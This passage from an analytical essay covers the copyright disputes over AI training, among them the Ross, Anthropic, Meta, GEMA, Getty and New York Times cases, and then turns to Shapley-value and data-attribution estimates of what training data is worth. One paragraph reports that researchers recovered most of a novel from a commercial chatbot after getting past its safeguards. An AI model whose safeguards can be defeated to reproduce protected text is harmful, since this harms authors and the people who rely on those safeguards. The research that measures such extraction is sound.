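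That case works only on people who are willing to be impartial. Dennis isn't, and Yudkowsky sets aside projects run by people like him. Yudkowsky also admits that programmers can't avoid having some special influence, because they have to choose the method for working out what everyone wants. Before the AI starts to act, he would let them shut it down or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the likely outcome and say yes or no, but he would not let them keep adjusting the AI until they like the result.

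His plan would include everyone's wishes, but it would not be democratic in the usual sense, because at first nobody would vote and the AI would estimate what people want. If Miller is right that a vote protects people from domination, an estimate is a poor substitute, because anyone whose wishes the AI gets wrong has no independent way to resist. Bostrom and colleagues are more open to the idea, suggesting that if AI could learn everyone's preferences, political participation might come to seem quaint, although it might still be valuable in itself.

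Even an accurate estimate would not stop a majority from abusing its power. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 80% of humanity turns out to be selfish and votes to disenfranchise the other 20%. He accepts that his plan does not rule this out, but he refuses to include a bill of rights because he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Most constitutions, by contrast, protect certain rights and let later generations amend them. That seems wiser for decisions that people can reverse, which include most decisions about present-day AI. The danger of abuse does not justify leaving control with developers, who could abuse it too and are a far smaller group than any majority.

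### Control after the copyright cases

If courts around the world decided every copyright case in the developers' favour, the girl in Azerbaijan would be exactly as exposed as before. Even if the developers lost every case and paid every author in full, their models could still do the same things, and the same executives would still decide when to release the next one. A company could also train a dangerous model entirely on text it had written or licensed. The company would owe contributors nothing further, but the people endangered by the model would have just as strong a claim to a say in how it was controlled.

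Conversely, a developer might train a harmless spam filter on a million pirated novels. The novelists would have a serious complaint, but the public would have no risk-based reason to take control of the filter.

A court could affect control indirectly by ordering a developer to destroy a model. But this would give copyright owners a veto, and a publisher could waive it in return for a licence fee without making anyone safer.

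Risk and legitimacy do not determine who should receive the profits of a safe and useful model once its developer has compensated people for the danger. Someone could consistently believe that those profits belong to the company, that authors should get licence fees, and that the public should decide how much risk the company may take.

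## Whether training on others' work is lawful

Judges in the United States, Germany and Britain have disagreed about whether a developer may train on other people's work without permission, largely because the facts of the cases differ. One case concerned a search engine for legal research, built to compete for a rival's customers, and another concerned a company that kept millions of pirated books on its servers, so a ruling in one is often a poor guide to the other.

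### A search engine trained on a rival's summaries

The first US appeals court ruling on AI training came in September 2026 and concerned a search engine that could not generate text. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built it for lawyers. When a lawyer typed a question in plain English, it returned passages from a collection of about ten million judicial opinions, which are not under copyright.

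Ross needed examples of good replies to train its engine. According to the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Ross closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

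Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross in February 2025. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* describes this as the first US ruling on whether using works as AI training data was fair use. Bibas found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Two of the four fair use factors favoured Ross, because headnotes are not very creative and Ross's users never saw them. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes him as saying that the amount taken should be judged by how much the copier has "made accessible to a public". But he gave more weight to the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, which both favoured Thomson Reuters.

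To defend the purpose of its copying, Ross relied on older cases that allowed copying the public never sees. In one, a games company copied the code of Sega's games to find out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Bibas distinguished these cases because the copying in them was necessary for innovation. Ross's copying was not, since its contractor could have written the questions without the headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), Sag, a law professor at Emory University, finds this unconvincing. Courts allowed Google to scan whole books to make them searchable, and Sag thinks Bibas came closest to explaining how Ross's case differed when he said that Ross's engine retrieved opinions much as Westlaw does.

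Bibas counted harm to two markets, one for legal research and a potential one for AI training data. He put the burden on Ross to prove that the second market did not exist, and Ross failed. That is hard for any developer to prove once others have started buying licences.

Ross appealed, and at the hearing in June 2026 its lawyer conceded that "at some level" Ross's product and Westlaw's were the same to a user, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Ross relied heavily on a decision from that April, in which the same court found that a website was probably entitled to republish copyrighted building standards that governments had written into law. But the standards' owner had failed to prove that it was losing business, whereas Thomson Reuters had better evidence.

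Three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, to compete directly with their owner. Ross argued that training a program is different from publishing headnotes, but TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes Montgomery-Reeves as calling the use "minimally transformative at best", because the training was only a step towards a rival research service. If other courts follow this approach, developers will have to show that the finished product serves a different purpose from the original works, not just that training is technically unlike reading or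 publishing.

The decision's effect on licensing markets is less clear. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court ruled out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Such a rule would seriously harm most developers, but it is much broader than Montgomery-Reeves's summary of the holding, which mentions creativity, similar purpose and direct competition. Ross wanted Westlaw's customers, so it would probably have lost even if nobody had sold a licence for training data.

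Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's system was "not a generative AI" and created no new expression. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect people to test her reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to words when there are only a few ways to state an idea. For example, there are few ways to say in one sentence that a contract requires an offer and an acceptance.

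Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Even if the decision stands, it does not bind federal courts in California or New York, where authors and publishers have brought most of the important chatbot cases.

### Bought books and pirated books

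In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, that the chatbot training in their cases was fair use. In the first case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a permanent central library and trained models on selections from it.

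Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He called the training "exceedingly transformative", and it mattered that the authors had not alleged that Claude reproduced their books for users. He thought their complaint that Claude would help people write competing books was no different from complaining that schools teach children to write well. He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had bought, because it had merely replaced each paper copy with a more convenient one. But he did not excuse the pirated library. Anthropic had kept those copies whether or not it ever trained on them, and buying a book later did not undo the earlier theft.

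Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the New York litigation against OpenAI, that getting training material from disreputable sources is not a separate use, and that courts should consider it under market harm. A judge who took this approach would weigh the lost sale of a book against the benefits of the whole training project, and the lost sale would usually look small. The pirated library would be very hard to defend if the judge considered it on its own, as Alsup did.

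Under Nozick's theory, a developer could not separate the training from the piracy as sharply as Alsup did, because the theft would be part of the history of any model trained on the stolen copies.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

After the ruling, Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone who owned rights in the pirated books that met certain conditions. Under US law, a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The final list contained 482,460 works, so Anthropic risked paying between about $360 million and $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025, and Mills reports that final approval came in July 2026.

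Anthropic had downloaded about 14 files for every work on the list. Some files were duplicates, and many other books did not qualify, because the settlement covered only books that had a standard identifying number and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the money equally unless their contract set a different split.

The settlement releases Anthropic from claims over what it did with the listed books before 25 August 2025, but gives it no license to use them after that, including for training. Authors can still sue if Claude reproduces their text. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy or retrain any model.

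Anthropic paid $3,100 per book to settle a piracy claim, so that figure is not the price of training on a book. If it had instead bought a second-hand copy of the same novel for $10, it could have lawfully scanned the copy and trained on it under Alsup's ruling. The novelist would have received nothing, because authors earn no royalty on second-hand sales, yet her sentences would have affected the weights in the same way. The difference in payment depends entirely on how Anthropic got the book, which is a sensible way to deter piracy but a poor guide to what she deserves for her contribution.

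### Market dilution

In the second San Francisco case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta, which had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but he wrote that the authors had "made the wrong arguments" and that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

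Chhabria considered three kinds of market harm. The first was that Llama might repeat the books, but the evidence showed that it would not produce more than about 50 words of any of them. The second was the loss of licence fees, which he refused to count. The third was market dilution, in which people use a model to produce so many competing works that the originals sell fewer copies. He thought this argument could often win a case, but the authors had barely raised it and had offered no evidence that Llama had reduced their sales.

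The table sets out how the judges applied the four factors. "For" means that a factor favoured fair use.

| Factor | *Ross*, district court | *Bartz*, training | *Bartz*, pirated library | *Kadrey*, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Against | For | Against | For |
| Nature of the original | For | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | For | For | Against | For |
| Market harm | Against | For | Against | For, on the evidence offered |
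| Result | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

In every column, the result matches the first factor, purpose, and the fourth, market harm. Novelists lost despite winning the second factor, and Ross lost despite winning two factors. The main dispute is therefore over purpose and market harm, and dilution is the most contested kind of market harm.

Suppose a beginner's guide to growing tomatoes sells 1,000 copies a year. A developer trains a model on it and on thousands of other gardening books, and people use the model to publish 200 new guides. None of them copies a sentence, but the first guide's sales fall to 600. The 400 lost sales normally don't count under copyright law, because anyone may write a rival book about tomatoes. Chhabria would count them, because the developer copied the guide to make the model that produced its rivals. He expected the damage to vary widely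 and to be smaller for famous novelists than for unknown ones.

The same 200 guides would have appeared if the developer had left out this particular book, so its author can't easily show that copying it harmed her. Sag argues that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms of this kind. This objection is serious, but every gardening writer could lose for the same reason, even though the model could not have written about tomatoes if it had been trained on none of their books. That would be an odd result, and a group claim is better suited to the problem.

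Counting lost licence fees against the user seems to assume that the use was not fair, because the owner loses a fee only if the user would otherwise have had to pay. Alsup and Chhabria rejected the lost-fee argument for roughly this reason, while Bibas accepted it. The argument is less circular once a market for licences exists. In 1994 the federal appeals court in New York counted lost fees against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had already set up a practical way to sell permission.

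The U.S. Copyright Office recognised both kinds of harm in its May 2025 report, though it admitted that the dilution theory was untested. It took no blanket position on whether training is fair use. It thought that non-commercial research was likely to be fair if the model could not reproduce parts of the works. It thought that a developer was unlikely to have a defence if it copied creative works from pirate sites to generate competing material when it could reasonably have bought licences. The Office released the report as a pre-publication version on 9 May, and the Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office the next day.

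Courts do not have to follow the Office, but rights holders' lawyers can use its reasoning. In a brief against Ross, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and its allies called dilution "a recognized and compelling copyright harm" in AI training cases. "Recognized" overstated the theory's legal standing, because Chhabria had discussed it in a case the plaintiff authors lost.

### Opting out in Europe

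EU copyright law has a list of specific exceptions instead of fair use. Two of them, adopted in 2019, cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. One lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. The other lets everyone else, including AI companies, copy lawfully accessible works for mining unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material on the internet, the owner must do this in a machine-readable form.

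If the publisher of a news website does nothing, a developer may copy its articles, analyse them and keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires. If the publisher posts a valid reservation of rights, a commercial developer needs a licence, but a university can still copy the articles for research if it has lawful access to them.

Courts have not fully settled what counts as a machine-readable refusal to allow copying. In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled a dataset of links to images with descriptions. His picture agency's website prohibited automated copying, but in ordinary English. A Hamburg court ruled against him in 2024 because LAION's work counted as research, although it suggested that ordinary English might be enough now that AI can understand it. In December 2025 an appeals court also rejected his claim, finding that the prohibition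 had not been machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made its copy. This is harsh on owners who wrote a clear refusal before a standard format existed.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers who sell general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting these reservations, and its preamble says this applies wherever the training took place. Without such a rule, a developer could train in a country with weaker protection and then sell the model in Europe, at an advantage over developers that had followed European law.

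### Whether a model contains the works

The opt-out concerns copies that developers make before and during training. A court in Munich had to decide whether the finished model is also a copy. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs after ChatGPT repeated much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns, not songs, and that users are responsible for what they ask for.

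The court ruled for GEMA in November 2025. It held that the lyrics were present in the weights because they could be retrieved, even though they took the form of probabilities spread over billions of numbers. It also held that the mining exception covers the copies a developer makes to analyse works, but not a model that retains the works. On this view, if a songwriter forgets to opt out, a developer may analyse her lyrics but still needs permission if its model memorises them.

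A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability of using millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain, so the judge never decided whether the training would have been lawful there.

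Getty still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one because they had never contained Getty's pictures. She found only limited infringement of Getty's trade marks, where the model had reproduced Getty's watermark. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal against the ruling on infringing copies.

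The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, and both could be right about their own cases. The Munich court had evidence that the model could repeat particular songs, while the London judge was considering a model that did not store the pictures. But the courts' reasoning would lead to different results for a model that stored some works and not others, and researchers have found such models.

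In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues tested 13 models whose weights are publicly available. They measured the share of each book that a model would reproduce word for word, in 50-token passages, at least half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for a similar-sized first-generation Llama model. The newer model had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, the figure was 0.13%. Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest models had not memorised most books.

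Those models are free to download, so it was still unclear whether books could also be extracted from commercial chatbots, which have safeguards against repeating them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four chatbots in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after overcoming its safeguards. They recovered 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without having to overcome safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped producing the text after 4%.

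These results are strong evidence that models learn more than general patterns, but weak evidence that they store everything, because Harry Potter is an extreme case. Fans have quoted it so widely online that the same passage may appear hundreds of times in a model's training data. The four commercial models also date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. If storing a work in the weights is what infringes copyright, J. K. Rowling has a strong claim over several models, while most novelists have none. Copyright would then reward the authors whose books are quoted most widely, even though how often a book is quoted is only loosely related to how much a model learned from it.

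It is also unclear whether a stored passage should matter if hardly anyone sees it. Sag thinks courts should look at what a model produces "under realistic conditions", and most users do not try to extract a whole novel. This approach is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers, because the developer controls the safeguards, but less reasonable for a model that anyone can download, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

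The EU's Court of Justice can settle some of these disagreements for the whole union. In 2025 a Hungarian court sent it questions from *Like Company v. Google*, in which a news publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked whether a chatbot's answer that partly matches a news article makes that article available to the public, whether training counts as copying, and, if so, whether the mining exception allows it. A broad reading of the exception could undermine the Munich judgment, while a narrow one could require developers to get licences for much of the training they now do without permission.

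### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The US case that most directly tests the fair use defence is in New York. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, traces it to separate lawsuits that the Authors Guild and *The New York Times* filed in 2023. In April 2025 these and similar cases, a dozen in all, went to one judge, Sidney Stein. The defendants include OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported in late November that both sides had finished their written arguments and that Stein would next schedule a hearing. He had not yet ruled on fair use.

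*The Times* argues that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its work on a huge scale to build commercial substitutes for it. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), OpenAI replies that nobody owns reported facts and cites studies suggesting that people do not use ChatGPT in place of the newspaper. PPC Land reports that OpenAI found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the news publishers counted 10.8 million articles that OpenAI had taken.

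Both figures could be accurate. OpenAI's is about one reproduction in every 830,000 chats, which is good evidence that few people use ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles for free. But it does not count close paraphrases, or readers who get the gist of a story from the chatbot instead of visiting the newspaper's website. The publishers' figure shows how much copying took place, but not whether it did any harm. If Stein cares mainly about what reaches the public, as Bibas did when he considered the amount taken, OpenAI's figure is more useful. If he accepts the market dilution argument, neither figure helps much, and the publishers will need evidence about traffic and subscriptions.

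Precedents from the federal appeals court in New York help both sides. The court approved Google's book scanning in 2015, and it had earlier approved a digital library that let people search scanned books and gave blind readers access to them. Sag relies on these decisions to argue that the San Francisco judges did not invent a new rule for AI. But the publishers can point to the same court's Texaco ruling.

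Stein has allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs. Hendrix reports that publishers, actors and screenwriters mostly support the plaintiffs, as does the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and much of the technology industry support OpenAI. Libraries' digital collections depend on fair use, so they have their own reasons to defend it, and the dispute is not simply between artists and technology companies.

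The US government also supports OpenAI. According to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*, the Justice Department told Judge Stein that training generative tools on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. That position conflicts with much of what the Copyright Office wrote a year earlier, and Stein does not have to follow either of them. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, notes that OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs and mentioned none from the other side. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday". However, a court does not have to decide what the newspaper deserves to rule on fair use.

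The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes a position between the two sides. Rijo reports that the foundation considers training ChatGPT's models probably fair, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably unfair. The distinction matters because a chatbot that looks up this morning's news is much closer to a substitute for a newspaper than one that learned English from last year's news. Stein could rule for OpenAI on training and still leave it liable for reproducing live articles in ChatGPT's answers.

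His decision will not end the litigation, because the losing side will almost certainly appeal. Claims Journal reports that authors, news outlets and record labels have filed dozens of other lawsuits. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, partly for getting around technical barriers on their websites. They may need to show that these barriers were more than requests. In December 2025, Stein ruled against the digital publisher Ziff Davis, finding that it had not shown that instructions telling bots to stay away counted as a technical barrier under US law, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

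### What a court ruling leaves open

Fair use is all or nothing. If training is fair use, the developer owes copyright owners no payment for it, however much it earns. A judge who thinks that training should be allowed but that authors should receive 2% of the revenue cannot order this under fair use, although a legislature could. A victory for OpenAI would therefore mean that copyright law does not require it to get permission, but it might still owe copyright owners something morally.

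Ziff Davis also claimed that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles, much as Henrietta Lacks's family had claimed about her cells. Stein dismissed this claim because federal copyright law displaces state law on the point, so he did not have to decide whether the enrichment was unjust. If he later finds that the training was fair use, no court will have answered that question. People could still believe that OpenAI has a moral debt to publishers, but the publishers would have no legal way to collect it.

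Breaking the law also does not prove that a developer owes a large moral debt. Many of the conditions for winning a case, such as whether a publisher registered a copyright on time, have little to do with what anyone deserves. The law also differs between countries. A German songwriter whose lyrics a model has memorised can rely on the Munich judgment, while an American songwriter in the same position has to argue about fair use. It is hard to believe that one deserves more than the other.

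Even when copyright owners win, they don't usually gain control over the model. The authors who settled with Anthropic received money but no say in what it does with Claude. Thomson Reuters did better because its rival, Ross, closed. But it did not acquire the right to run Ross's search engine, and lawyers lost an alternative to Westlaw.

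## How much of a model's value comes from its training data

Meta defended its use of pirated books partly by arguing, in its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), that any individual book makes "an infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance". Judge Chhabria, in a passage that the Authors Guild quotes, wrote that "books make for especially valuable training data". Both claims can be true, because Meta was talking about one book and Chhabria about books in general.

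The value of training data depends on how much of it you imagine removing. Llama would be practically the same without one particular novel, but it wouldn't exist if all human writing were removed. It also wouldn't exist without chips or Meta's engineers. If we credited the writing, the engineers and the chips each with everything that would be lost without them, we would count the model's whole value three times.

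### Averaging over every order of joining

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a joint product without this double counting. His method credits each participant with the amount by which the project's value rises when they join, averaged over every possible order in which the participants could join one at a time. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The shares always add up to the value of the whole, so the Shapley value is a candidate for the scheme that Nozick thought nobody had devised for dividing added value.

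Suppose two newspapers print the same agency reports, and a developer with one or both of their archives can make a model worth $6 million. The three can join in six orders. In four of them, the developer joins after at least one newspaper and gets credit for the full $6 million. In the other two, the developer comes first, and the credit goes to whichever newspaper comes next. On average, the developer gets $4 million and each newspaper gets $1 million, and these averages are their Shapley values. Removing one newspaper at a time would instead give each a value of zero, because the other could replace it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, prefer the Shapley value partly for this reason, since training data is full of duplicates.

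The same method works for millions of contributors. *Ownership and the Production Function* (Shapley and Shubik, 1967) considered a capitalist and landless peasants. Here the developer takes the capitalist's place and the contributors take the peasants'. Assume the developer is indispensable and the contributors are identical, each supplying a tiny part of the data. Let the full model be worth 1, and a model trained on a fraction *t* of the data be worth *t* to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, half the data gives half the value. If *a* is 0.1, half the data gives 93% of the value, and a tenth gives 79%.

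In a random order, the developer is equally likely to join at any point between the first contributor and the last. Until then the data earns nothing. If a fraction *t* of the data is already there when the developer joins, the value jumps from 0 to *t*ᵃ, and the developer gets credit for the jump. Averaging over every possible *t* gives:

developer's share = ∫₀¹ *t*ᵃ d*t* = 1/(1 + *a*)

The contributors jointly get the rest, which is *a*/(1 + *a*).

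| *a* | Value with half the data | Developer's share | Contributors' joint share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 91% | 9% |

If *a* is 0.1 and the model is worth $100 billion, 100 million contributors would get about $91 each. They get so little because most of them join when there is already plenty of data.

If the contributors form a single union that supplies either all of the data or none of it, there are only two participants. Neither can produce anything alone, so each gets half, whatever *a* is. The contributors' share rises from 9% to 50%, although the data and the model are the same. Anyone who uses the Shapley value first has to decide whether to count contributors individually or as a group, and experiments can't settle that choice.

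The calculation also leaves out several participants. If a chipmaker is as indispensable as the developer, the two get 1/(2 + *a*) each, and when *a* is 0.1 the contributors' share falls from 9% to 5%. Counting the scientists whose earlier discoveries made the model possible would reduce everyone else's share further. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *worked examples of shapley values* makes a similar point about a factory, whose owner's share shrinks once you count the builders and the police. But if five interchangeable developers were competing, none of them would be indispensable, and the contributors' share would rise to about 20%.

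It's also unclear how to measure value. A model that scores 5% lower than its rivals on a test might lose nearly all its customers, so a little extra data could greatly increase revenue even if it raises test scores only slightly. Contributors also differ, since some kinds of writing improve a model much more than others.

### Adding and removing books

The best evidence on this comes from Norway. In late 2023, organisations of Norwegian rights holders asked their government for compensation if developers used their work, and the culture ministry asked the National Library to find out what the work contributed. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of 17 models with 7 billion weights each. One learned from about 40 billion words, mostly web pages and other freely available text. Another learned from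 about 82 billion words, including about 26 billion from books and newspapers that publishers control and extra foreign-language text to keep the mix of languages the same. Both models went through the same number of training steps, and the second scored 6.73% higher on average.

If we treat those scores as value, halving the data reduced value by about 6%, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.09 and a joint share of roughly 8% for contributors. This estimate is very rough because the added text was not a random half of the data, and the books and newspapers made up only about a third of the larger dataset. But it suggests that the bottom row of the table is more realistic than the top one, at least for test scores.

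The researchers then trained the first model further on particular kinds of text. Newspapers raised its scores by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%. Fiction lowered them by 1.40% but made the model's writing more varied. The tests covered skills such as translation, grammar and general knowledge, so they measured little of what novelists do best. De la Rosa and colleagues recommend designing tests of creative writing and understanding of plots.

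The benefit of the copyrighted text almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English. One explanation is that a model trained on enough text gains little from more. Another is that Mistral had already been trained on similar books, in which case the starting model included their benefit. Some rights holders also objected to the release of the models after they saw the results. The researchers trained replacement models without the affected newspapers, about a billion words, and these performed about as well.

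Other studies have looked at Books3, the pirated collection in the Pile. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested whether models could fill in missing names in passages from 12,916 books. The models did better on books that were in Books3, and the difference was larger for less popular books, presumably because people quote famous ones all over the internet. An obscure novel may therefore be harder to replace as training data than one by J. K. Rowling, though mainly for answering questions about that novel. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that the reported gain of 21 to 23% depends on a very narrow definition of performance. He is right that few people use a chatbot to guess characters' names. But in *Stacked from One* (2026), models trained without Books3 in a later stage were also worse at predicting other text, a broader measure of performance.

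Specialist material seems harder to replace than general material. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) found that models with 1.5 billion weights had almost as much general knowledge when trained without data from websites that had opted out. But they did worse on biomedical questions when the data left out major publishers.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

A developer could also avoid unlicensed work altogether. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that was out of copyright or licensed for anyone to use for any purpose. They used it to train Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Comma averaged 54.7 on eleven tests, while five older models of the same size, trained for about as long on unlicensed text, averaged between 48.6 and 54.5.

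Comma was particularly good at programming, but it scored 62.6 on a test of everyday common sense, where the older models scored between 70.3 and 77.6. Kandpal and colleagues point out that open text includes few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. Qwen3 8B, a leading model of its size at the time, averaged 71.3 in their results. The gap between it and Comma is weak evidence about the effect of licensing, because Qwen3's developers had trained it on 36 times as much text. A shortage of open text may be the more serious problem. To train a second version of Comma on two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources as many as 16 times.

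In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by training otherwise identical models on nine datasets. Comma's dataset did worse than every curated dataset of mixed or unclear licensing at all four model sizes tested, up to 1.7 billion weights. Another permissively licensed dataset, MixtureVitae, nearly caught up with a popular collection of filtered web pages. Most of its progress came from two of the eleven tests, and on the other nine it still trailed, 0.59 to 0.64.

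Openly licensed text is therefore a decent but not yet full substitute for copyrighted text. Other developers have built on the idea. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a smaller model trained only on the Common Pile. The Dutch project described in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) combined open text with material that owners had licensed specifically to the project.

Substitutes like these considerably weaken copyright owners' claims. If open text alone would give a developer 80% of a model's value, copyright owners would be claiming part of the remaining 20%. With *a* at 0.1, their joint share of the whole would be about 2%. Even a union of all of them would get 10%.

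But the people who wrote the open text are contributors too. Research papers made up more than a quarter of Comma's training mixture, and questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums another 13%. Kandpal and colleagues admit that people who chose an open licence did not necessarily have AI training in mind. Comma is good evidence that a developer can manage without living novelists, but not without contributors altogether.

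### Tracing an output to its sources

These experiments measure the value of whole categories of text. Paying individuals by contribution requires working out which works influenced a model, a task researchers call data attribution. Calculating exact Shapley values would mean training a separate model on every combination of sources, and the number of combinations grows from 16 with four sources to more than a billion with 30.

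Wang and colleagues tried this with four painters. They measured how likely each version of an image model was to produce a given picture, and the painter whose style the picture resembled generally received the largest share. The researchers expect the method to work best with a handful of owners. Most contributors are very small sources, and the researchers warn that payments to such sources would be tiny and unreliable.

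A cheaper method, the influence function, estimates how a finished model's output would have changed if a particular text had been missing, without any retraining. Recent results are mixed:

- In *Under the Influence* (2026), the texts that influence functions picked out were relevant on average, but they did not always have the feature that the researchers were trying to trace.
- According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), simply matching words beats the more sophisticated methods on some tests and loses to them on others.
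- *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers actually changed the data.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) improve on some earlier methods but still call the question "a fundamental open problem".

Developers could also manipulate the measurements. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 20 old books and pretended that the writers of 15 of them were owed payment. TRAK, a common attribution method, at first gave those writers 72 cents of every dollar. The researchers then trained the model further on the 15 books and made it partly forget the other five. The writers' share fell to 26 cents, even though another AI model could now more easily match the output to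 the book it resembled. The share fell because TRAK looks for texts that would still change the model's weights, and a text the model has already learned well would barely change them.

To get this saving, a developer would have to accept a model much worse at predicting the authors' text, with accuracy falling from 68% to 48%. Under a second attribution method, the authors' pay fell only to 60 cents. Even so, it would be unwise to base royalties on a number that the company paying them can influence through ordinary training.

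Coarser schemes may work better. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes measuring the influence of a musician's whole catalogue instead of each song. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible general licence fee for everyone whose work is in the training data, with small extra payments when a model suggests something very similar to a rare creative element in a particular work. The general fee would be much easier to administer than the extra payments because it requires only a list of what the developer used.

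### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

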